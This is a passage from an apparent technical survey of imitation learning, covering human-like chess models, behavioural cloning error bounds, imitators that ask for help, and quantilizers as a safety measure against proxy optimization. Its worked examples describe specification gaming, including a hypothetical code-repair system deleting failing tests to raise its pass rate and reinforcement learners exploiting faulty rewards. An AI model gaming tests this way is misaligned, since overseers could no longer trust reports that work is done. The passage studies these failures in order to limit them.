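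This happens even at temperature 1. The earlier theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation, which is usually false of human writing. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than other people do. In the corresponding experiment, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. But the simulated experts still seem to have made their errors at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well models would do when most people share a misconception.

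A final experiment tested the model on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that town, and the model had to name who governs the person's birthplace. It answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. The model did more here than remove errors, though it only combined facts that people in the data already knew.

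Training a model on a mixed crowd therefore doesn't keep it at the level of the crowd's members. To preserve a particular group's errors, designers need to either train only on that group or give the model a label showing which group made each choice, and then sample at temperature 1. Even then, the model may be weaker than the people it copies.

### Allie's games against people

The best evidence of this comes from Allie, the chess model that treats a game as a sequence of moves. It was trained on 91 million blitz games and takes both players' ratings as inputs. For each position, it predicts the next move, how long a person would think before playing it, and who will win. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports 7,483 games between Allie and 2,412 people on Lichess, whereas the opponents in *Transcendence* were all programs.

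The researchers wanted a program evenly matched with players at every level. They sorted opponents into groups 200 rating points wide and calculated the program's performance rating against each group. For instance, a program that scores 75% against players averaging 1500 has a performance rating of 1693. The *skill calibration error* is the absolute difference between the performance rating and the opponents' average rating, so here it would be 193 points. A program that scored 50% against every group would have an error of zero.

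They tested Allie in four versions, along with the original Maia networks. The first version drew moves at temperature 1, with its rating input set to match the opponent. The second always played its top choice, with the rating input set to 2500. The others added a search, which works roughly as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves, favouring those that its human-trained network considers likely.
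2. At the end of the line, it uses its prediction of who will win to score the position.
3. It adds this score to the running average for every move along the line.
4. It then starts again from the current position, giving more attention to moves whose averages are high.

One version repeated this 50 times for every move. The other also averaged 50 repetitions, but varied the number in proportion to how long it predicted a person would think, so it searched more where people slow down.

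| Version | Mean calibration error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest network | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at temperature 1 | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always its top choice | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search scaled to thinking time | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was a good match for beginners but far too weak for experts. When it sampled its moves, it scored 11% against players rated above 2400. Always playing its top choice, which is equivalent to the lowest temperature, made it nearly 700 points too strong for players rated 1100 and 240 points too weak for those rated 2500. So no single temperature would have matched players at every level.

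Scaling the search to thinking time reduced the average error to 49 points and the largest to 95. Both versions searched the same amount on average, but against 2500-rated players, the program gained 210 points over the fixed search just by shifting effort to the positions where people think longest. Each program played only about 1,500 games, spread over many rating groups, so the results against any one group could easily be off by a few dozen points. That is too little to explain the large gaps at 2500, but the difference between average errors of 49 and 80 is less certain.

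Move-matching accuracy again shows almost none of this, since adding either kind of search raised it by only 0.2 percentage points. But the sampling version and the one with scaled search were 392 rating points apart against experts, enough for the stronger to be expected to score about 90% against the weaker. A few bad moves per game can easily decide the result while hardly changing the percentage of moves matched.

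The scaled search also has a weakness, because Allie predicts thinking time without being given the time left on the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* reports that people in severe time trouble took 1.2 seconds per move on average. A model given the remaining time predicted 1.3 seconds, while a similar model without it predicted 3.1. A search scaled to 3.1 seconds would run more than twice as long as it should when people are playing worst. The program would then be too strong for its opponents in time trouble, even if it matched them well over the whole game.

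### Why copying experts took search

If a model learned the choices of 2500-rated players perfectly, it would play like a 2500-rated player without search. Allie fell short because it had not learned them well enough. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that imitation predicts human moves well but can fall short of expert strength because the model sometimes blunders. Strong opponents punish these blunders. If an imitator is one percentage point more likely than a real expert to make a losing mistake on each move, it will make at least one extra losing mistake in about a third of 40-move games (1 − 0.99^40 = 33%).

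These blunders probably happen because experts calculate. A strong player may notice an attractive capture, work out that it loses a piece three moves later, and play something else. The game record contains only the move they played. To copy the decision, a network has to detect from the position alone that the capture fails, or do something equivalent to the calculation. Otherwise it will give the capture too much probability, and may even rank it first. In that case, a low temperature makes the mistake certain, which would explain why always playing the top choice helped Allie so little against experts. A player rated 2038 complained that the version without search lost pieces for no apparent reason.

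*Matilda* tests this explanation more directly. It takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities and trains a small second network to adjust those probabilities. It compares two versions trained on the same games between strong players, only one of which received Stockfish's scores for the 16 moves. The scores reduced the loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most in positions where Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

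In Go, information from a search did not help to predict amateurs' moves, but it reduced the loss by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015, before they could study with superhuman Go programs, and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. The difference between the two periods is within the margin of error. These results make it less likely that search helps to predict top players' moves simply because those players have memorized what engines recommend.

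Experts also rely heavily on recognizing good moves at sight. Adriaan de Groot's studies found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players do. Consistent with this, Maia-3's top 16 moves included the move played in 99.7% of positions, even for players rated above 3000. An imitator seems good at proposing the moves an expert would consider but less good at checking which of them work.

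A network can also get this ability without searching during the game. The network that reached 2895 against people on Lichess only scores the positions one move ahead. It learned to score them from a strong engine's evaluations, so most of the searching was done before its training. Learning from an engine made it strong, but meant it was no longer copying people. Some of Allie's weakness may also come from its particular design. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 matches more human moves than Allie does, even when Allie uses search, although better predictions don't guarantee stronger play.

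A network may also learn to look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found signs that a Leela network represents future moves before choosing one, although nobody programmed it to. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), extends this work to longer plans and alternative moves. These results mean that a program with no explicit search may still plan to some extent, but they don't show that Maia or Allie does, because Leela's networks learned from games that a search had helped to produce.

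This weakens the claim that imitation avoids optimization. The claim holds up fairly well for weak and average players, whose strength Allie matched without any search. At expert level, the designers had to choose between an imitator that was clearly weaker than its demonstrators and one that also searched for winning moves. Allie's search is mild. It examines about 50 lines, starting from moves that people are likely to play, and its estimate of how good a position is comes from the results of human games. But it still favours moves that seem likely to win, whether or not a person would choose them.

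Adding a search to an imitator does little harm in chess, because winning is the actual goal and the final result shows whether a prediction was right. In most other work, the search would be guided by a proxy objective, and it could exploit the proxy's errors. The people most worth copying in such work are often experts who plan ahead. Pure imitation seems most likely to fall short when copying them, and designers will be most tempted to add a search there.

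## Behavioural cloning in long tasks and asking for help

In most of the chess tests, models predicted moves in positions that people had reached. A system working by itself has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions. In a long task, even an accurate imitator can drift into situations its demonstrators never faced, where it has no human behaviour to copy.

### Training on recorded actions

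Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy on recorded pairs of situation and human action, such as a camera image and the driver's steering angle. Maia learned this way. Behavioural cloning usually uses the same logarithmic loss, which is higher the less probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. Older theory often uses a simpler measure, the share of recorded situations in which the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator.

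Behavioural cloning doesn't require anyone to write down a score for the task, which is useful when people can do something but can't easily specify it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. It also warns that a low loss does not guarantee success once the policy is running, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that come up.

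### How one slip leads to another

Suppose a clone learns to drive from someone who always stays near the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the camera shows a view that is a little unusual in the recordings. The clone is less accurate on such views, so it may drift further, until it reaches the edge of the road, where its training gives it almost no guidance. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

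Human drivers drift too, but they usually notice and steer back. The clone's first slip may have been one a person would make, but a person would not then drive off the road without correcting. An error profile only describes mistakes in situations that people get into, so a clone could match it perfectly in those situations and still fail in others in ways that no person would.

Small error rates add up quickly. If a clone has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step, it has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999^1000). A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

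How much this matters depends on whether the clone can recover. The table compares the average number of wrong steps when each slip affects only one step with the average when the clone never recovers from its first slip.

| Length of task | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 5 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 19 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

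Going from 100 steps to 200 doubles the damage for a clone that recovers, but nearly quadruples it for one that doesn't.

### The quadratic bound and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and a policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations that the demonstrator meets. Over T steps:

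policy's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

A longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect more remaining steps, which is why T is squared in the bound. With ε at 0.001 and T at 1,000, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 1,000. No policy can incur a higher cost than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that nobody can improve the bound in general, because in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of T.

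They proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

The best policy from this process satisfies a bound that grows only in proportion to T:

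policy's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate of any available policy on the situations collected during training. Those situations include the ones the learner's own mistakes lead to, so its training also covers what to do after a mistake. The most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, is u. If the demonstrator could always recover at a cost of 5, the extra cost over 1,000 steps would be about 5 plus the constant. But if one mistake can spoil every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

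Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human demonstrator. But it may be less suited to copying human errors, because in step 3 a person says what they would do in a situation that somebody else caused. They may answer more carefully than they would have acted when driving, or less carefully because nothing is at stake. Either way, the policy would learn a somewhat different error profile.

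### A better bound, except for inconsistent people

For years, the quadratic bound made plain behavioural cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this was partly a result of how researchers had analysed it. The argument assumes a deterministic demonstrator, who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the clone first disagrees with such a demonstrator, its run is identical to the one the demonstrator would have produced. How far the clone can fall short of the demonstrator therefore depends on the share of whole runs that contain any disagreement.

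They proved that training with the logarithmic loss makes this share small. With probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and R is the most reward a whole run can earn. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. If each step can earn up to 1, R and the shortfall both grow linearly with the length, as the shortfall does with DAgger. They also proved that asking the demonstrator extra questions cannot improve on this in general.

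This is consistent with the 63% figure, which assumed a fixed slip rate per step. With enough recordings of full-length runs, the clone's chance of slipping anywhere in a run becomes small, however long the runs are. But the result holds only if the learner uses the same policy at every step and one of its N policies matches the demonstrator exactly.

Real people are not deterministic, which makes their errors harder to imitate. If a player falls for a trap a quarter of the time, the imitator has to estimate that probability, which takes more data than identifying a fixed rule. The imitator's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. In the worst case, keeping the total shortfall constant in a task twice as long takes four times as many runs, compared with twice as many for a deterministic demonstrator. Asking the demonstrator more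 questions doesn't, in general, remove the need for this extra data. However, when no single choice has much effect on the final result, the number of runs needed grows only linearly with the length of the task.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments, in which the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close a series of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer series need a more complicated policy. The demonstrators were neural networks and the clones had the same design, so a perfect copy was always possible.

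A learner almost certainly has no exact model of a human demonstrator, so it can at best do nearly as well as the best model it has. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that, in this situation, any method that predicts one step at a time can fall short of that best model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Other methods can avoid this growth in principle, but they need far more computation. Long tasks are therefore still difficult for a behavioural clone of a person, even though the original argument overstated the problem.

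### When actions are continuous

A chess model can choose exactly the move that a person chose, but a robot that should turn its wrist by 12.3 degrees will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grew by 1% per step would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

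This can happen even with a stable machine, in which disturbances die away if nobody does anything. The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot distinguish using its recordings. Each has a demonstrator who controls it well but whose habits would destabilize the other machine, so a learner that copies closely risks destabilizing the machine it has. Sending no commands would keep either machine stable, but it would be a bad copy of the demonstrator. In a simulation of this kind, sending no commands and sending random commands both eventually worked better than every learned policy.

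The result for stable machines covers only fairly simple policies, whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation, apart from random noise that is the same in every situation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics avoid the exponential growth. One is *action chunking*, in which a policy picks a sequence of actions from each observation, giving a stable machine time to settle. The other, which they recommend for machines that are not stable by themselves, is adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data show how the demonstrator recovers. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require asking the demonstrator anything after the recording is finished. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as methods that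 repeatedly query the demonstrator.

A demonstrator's own mistakes may sometimes have the same benefit as added noise, since someone who never makes a mistake never shows how to recover from one. A model trained on recordings of fallible people might therefore be more robust than one trained on recordings of a flawless expert, provided that the people recover from their mistakes.

### What the robot cannot see

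Chunking also helps for a reason specific to human demonstrators. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They could predict a person's action best from the camera view ten time steps earlier, and less well from the current view. This suggests that people were acting partly on what they had seen earlier, since otherwise the current view would be at least as informative. Robots designed to act on old observations succeeded about as often as robots that used chunking.

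People also remember what they have done and what they were planning to do. Someone who pauses before picking up a cup knows how long they have been waiting, but a clone that sees only the current image doesn't, and might keep waiting. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared programmed demonstrators that used only the current situation with demonstrators that also used the past. Robots that learned from the first kind did best when they looked again after every action, while robots that learned from the second kind did better when they committed to longer sequences of actions. In a furniture-assembly task, this difference between demonstrators mattered much more than reducing compounding error with a variant of DAgger. Robots that could see enough of the past no longer benefited from long sequences.

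In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They programmed demonstrators that could produce unlimited data and moved as people do, with smooth and varied motions, plans lasting many steps, and occasional mistakes followed by recoveries. On two basic tasks, clones that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did far better. When the demonstrators made a new plan at every step, the gap narrowed but did not close, which suggests that compounding error and reliance on the past both contribute.

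Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they found that showing clones more of the past could make them perform worse, even though it lowered their training loss. This may be because clones learn to repeat their own last action, since people usually continue what they are doing. Zeng and colleagues used a network designed to handle long histories, which may explain the different results, but this hasn't been settled.

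Park and Levine also gave clones the same information with some of the numbers rescaled. The clones' losses were almost identical, but their success rates differed greatly. Similarly, move-matching accuracy in chess hardly reflects how strongly a program plays. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a clone will fail only in human ways.

### Asking a person when the models disagree

DAgger learns from mistakes that the policy makes while it acts, and the older theory assumes that the task restarts after each attempt. That assumption works for a racing game, but a car on a real road might not be able to restart after a crash.

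Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for tasks that never restart. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight for how plausible it is. At every step, it does the following:

1. Update the weights, so that models that predicted the demonstrator's past actions well gain weight.
2. Keep every model that is still plausible. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
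3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 100%, and with the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose instead.

Suppose two models of a driver remain.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Steer left | 20% | 30% | 20% |
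| Accelerate | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the driver | – | – | 20% |

The pessimistic imitator never accelerates on its own here, because according to one plausible model the driver never would. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the models equal weight would average them and accelerate 5% of the time. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that in an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator doesn't know enough to rule out many actions, including some the demonstrator would never take. They suggest using the pessimistic imitator to restrain an optimizer.

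Pessimism of this kind doesn't remove human errors. If every plausible model predicts that a driver brakes too late 5% of the time, the imitator will also brake too late 5% of the time without asking for help. It asks only when it is unsure what the person would do, however likely the person is to be wrong.

### How often it asks

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves for good once it becomes clear that the recommendations don't follow their tastes, and a client who always wants a star leaves after a single failure. The imitator starts with 531,441 possible models of the agent. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever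 left. About three-eighths of the steps involve a request, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of requests.

They also proved a general limit on the asking:

expected sum of (asking probability)³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

A is the number of possible actions, and w is the initial weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Because the sum is finite even over an endless run, the imitator cannot keep asking at a steady rate. If it asked with a probability of 10% forever, every step would add 0.001 to the sum, which would grow without limit. The imitator can still ask infinitely often if its questions become rarer fast enough. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator would ask around 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop.

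The limit is nearly useless as a practical estimate. In the restaurant example, where α is 10^−14 and there are 17 possible actions, the right-hand side comes to about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight. The simulations are much better evidence that the imitator might ask a tolerable number of questions, but they cover only a toy problem.

### What the guarantee protects against

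If the true model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator chooses as usual. Suppose the imitator has a 20% chance of asking at some step, and the demonstrator would take a particular action there once in a million times. The combined system takes that action at most 1.2 times in a million, and it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

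Over many steps, these small increases can multiply, so it matters that requests for help become rare. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator is unlikely enough to cause some event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. But the bound on the imitator's risk falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's risk. With numbers like those in the restaurant example, the bound would give no information about the imitator's risk of causing an accident that the demonstrator causes once in a billion runs.

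All of this assumes that the list of models contains the demonstrator's exact policy. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, though they think a close approximation might be enough. The designers also have to set α well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. If they do, the imitator will probably never discard the true model. In the restaurant example, the chance of discarding it is at most about 5 in a billion. A smaller α makes this mistake less likely but leads to more questions. The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that the world and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. And a person has to be available to answer in time, which would be hard to arrange in a moving car.

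A learner has to assume something about its demonstrator. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general a learner must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a set that is learnable when mistakes can't be catastrophic, the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to tasks in which actions can permanently change what is possible later. They also assume that what the learner learns in one situation applies to similar ones.

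### Why nobody can run it yet

The restaurant imitator could check every model on its list because the agent's behaviour depended on only 12 numbers. For a real person, Cohen and colleagues suggest listing all computer programs that could describe the person's policy and giving more weight to shorter ones. If the list includes only programs whose running time grows in proportion to their input, the imitator is computable in principle. But the number of candidate programs doubles with each extra bit of length, reaching about 10^30 at 100 bits, and a useful model of a person would surely be much longer. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues call the method intractable and say they lack the tools to test it empirically.

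A practical version would have to replace the full list with a few trained networks, and the imitator would ask for help when they disagree. In earlier experiments, similar schemes reduced both errors and requests for help, but only in tasks that restart. The guarantee would not carry over, because networks trained on the same recordings could all be wrong about a new situation in the same way. They would then agree, and the imitator would act without asking.

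## Quantilizers and the choice among the better human actions

To build a system that does better than its demonstrators but doesn't pursue a high score regardless of the consequences, designers can have it choose at random among the better things people do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, called such a system a quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. Its main attraction is a mathematical guarantee that its expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the harm people would cause, however badly the score represents what the designers want.

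### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, usually the probabilities with which people would take each action in the situation at hand. It also has a proxy objective that gives every action a score. For some number q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer does the following:

1. Rank the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the actions' base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
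3. Draw one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Every action above the cut-off then has this probability:

quantilizer's probability = base probability / q

Actions below the cut-off get zero probability. An action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. If several actions tie there, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remainder among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

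Suppose a company wants a program repaired, and the proxy objective is the percentage of the program's automated tests that pass. A complete repair scores 95 because a few of the tests are unreliable. Deleting the failing tests scores 100, and one programmer in a hundred would do it.

| Action | Score | People (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the failing tests | 100 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
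| Repair the whole fault | 95 | 24% | 48% | 90% | 0% |
| Repair part of it | 60 | 35% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Give up | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that always takes the highest-scoring action people ever take. In between, it can be much more useful than an imitator. At q = 0.1, it repairs the whole fault 90% of the time, compared with 24% for people, but it cheats ten times as often as they do.

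### The 1/q bound

No action is ever more than 1/q times as likely under a quantilizer as under its base distribution. Actions above the cut-off reach this limit exactly, and all the others stay at or below it. The bound on expected harm follows directly. Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does that the proxy objective leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, then:

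quantilizer's expected harm = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × c(a) / q = people's expected harm / q

According to MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful or why for this bound to hold. Demski and Garrabrant write that designers can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

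Suppose people in some job would cause a catastrophe in one decision out of a million. A 0.01-quantilizer based on them would cause a catastrophe in at most one decision out of 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 1 for the quantilizer and 0.01 for pure imitation. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is up to 63% for the quantilizer and about 1% for the imitator.

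The quantilizer reaches this limit only if all the catastrophic actions score in the top 1%. If they all score below the cut-off, it never takes them. A maximizer has no such limit, and if a catastrophic action has the highest score, the maximizer takes it every time. The quantilizer's limit is reassuring only if people rarely cause catastrophes.

### Why the choice has to be random

Suppose the designers require that the system's expected harm be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the harms turn out to be. Taylor also proved that, among all policies that meet this requirement, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

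The proof begins with a policy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as people do. If all the harm came from that action, the policy would break the requirement, so every action's probability can be at most 1/q times its base probability. The policy with the highest score under these limits is a q-quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

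This assumes that the system makes a single decision, that the designers know the base distribution, and that the hidden part of an action's value can only be a harm. It also assumes that the designers know nothing about which actions are harmful. If they know something about this, they may be able to do better.

The proof also shows why a quantilizer doesn't just take the action at the 99th percentile every time. If people take that action once in 1,000 decisions, always taking it makes it 1,000 times as likely, and it might be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes a similar objection to choosing the single action with the best weighted sum of score and human-likeness. If the actions are continuous, like steering angles, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on how much worse than people such a method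 could be.

### Many decisions in a row

The bound weakens quickly when a quantilizer makes a new choice at every step. Suppose people trading a share are equally likely to buy or sell each minute, and the proxy objective favours buying. A 0.5-quantilizer buys every time, whereas people would buy ten times in a row in only one case out of 1,024. If ten purchases in a row could set off a market crash, the quantilizer is 1,024 times as likely as people to cause one this way, even though no single choice became more than twice as likely.

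A quantilizer that chooses separately at each of n steps can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it is under the human distribution. This factor passes a million after 20 steps if q is 0.5, and reaches a million after three steps if q is 0.01.

This doesn't matter if the harm from each action doesn't depend on earlier actions. If every purchase did a small, separate amount of harm, a 0.5-quantilizer would do at most twice as much harm as people over any number of steps. It does matter when harm depends on a combination of actions, or when early choices lead to situations that people seldom reach. In those situations the designers may have no reliable base distribution, for the same reason that a behavioural clone has nothing to copy there.

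One answer is to quantilize whole policies, so the system draws one policy for the whole task from the top fraction q of the policies people might follow. The factor of 1/q then applies to the whole run, however many steps it has, but the system gives up much of the improvement. In the trading example, people buy five times in ten minutes on average, and a 0.5-quantilizer that draws whole ten-minute plans buys about 6.2 times. To buy all ten times, it would need a q of 1/1,024, which allows the same factor of 1,024 as choosing each step separately.

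A less drastic answer assumes that hidden harms belong to particular situations and add up over time. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, lists a 2018 proposal of this kind by Vanessa Kosoy, called *quantilal control*. It compares how much of its time a policy spends in each situation with how much people spend there. If people spend 1% of their time in some situation and the policy spends 4%, the ratio is 4. The method looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value:

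guaranteed value = average proxy score − η × largest ratio for any situation

Here η is the maximum hidden harm that human behaviour does on average. If the policy visits a situation that people never visit, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that the number of situations is finite and the designers know how actions lead from one situation to another. The method also misses harms that depend on a sequence of actions, like the run of purchases, unless each situation includes a record of the relevant earlier actions.

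### When hidden benefits matter too

Taylor's guarantee covers only hidden harms, but an action can also have hidden benefits. Carey studied both by defining the *robust reward problem*, in which the true value of an action is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. The system is given the explicit reward and human demonstrations, and must find the policy with the best guaranteed value over all the implicit rewards consistent with that information.

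Some assumption about the demonstrations is necessary, since otherwise any policy could turn out to be terrible. Carey assumes that the demonstrators' implicit reward is at least −k on average. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention some requirement, but will then at least satisfy it when showing how to do the task. If the implicit reward is never positive, a q-quantilizer has this guarantee:

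average true value ≥ average explicit reward − k/q

Suppose k is 0.5 and people's actions have an average explicit reward of 10, with the best tenth averaging 20 and the best hundredth averaging 25. Imitation guarantees a true value of 9.5, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 20 − 5, or 15, and a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees 25 − 50, or −25. The 0.1-quantilizer has the best guarantee of the three. If the best tenth averaged only 12, however, its guarantee would be 7, which is worse than imitation's.

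Carey proved that the best choice depends on what the implicit reward can be:

| Implicit reward | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | A quantilizer, for some q |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Either imitation or maximization |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitation |

Hidden benefits cause trouble because a quantilizer can lose them while keeping the hidden harm they offset. Suppose half of people's decisions in a job have hidden benefits worth 1,000 and the other half do hidden harm worth 1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look fine. If the proxy objective slightly favours the harmful half, a 0.5-quantilizer makes only harmful decisions and loses 1,000 each time. The expected harm only doubles, as the bound allows, but there are no benefits left to balance it. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers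 do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

### Early experiments in small worlds

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested a simple quantilizer on a grid of tiles. One tile had a reported reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes reported reward, settled on the faulty tile and received a true reward of about 0.01 per step, even with four goal tiles.

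The quantilizer explored the whole grid, picked a random tile from those whose reported reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, it earned an average of 0.77. With one goal tile, it earned 0.05 at the same threshold and 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2. Results varied greatly between runs because a run that landed on the faulty tile earned almost nothing.

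The experiment involved no people, so it shows only that random choice helps when good options greatly outnumber faulty ones. Everitt and colleagues also proved that, in this case, the quantilizer loses no more than about 6% of the highest possible reward if the observed reward is false in at most 0.1% of situations. They assume that the agent can stay in any situation and that high-reward situations are common.

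They also warn against choosing at random among high-scoring policies without further safeguards. If many routes lead to the same faulty tile, the top policies may all end there. They propose choosing among policies that earn their rewards in different places. A human base distribution would also help, but only if people seldom take the routes to the faulty tile.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of human play.

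| Game | Recordings | Proxy objective | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Keep moving forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

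Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the recordings by the proxy objective, keeping the top fraction q, and training a behavioural clone on those recordings. The values of q ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01. The maximizers were reinforcement learning programs that learned to raise the proxy objective by trial and error.

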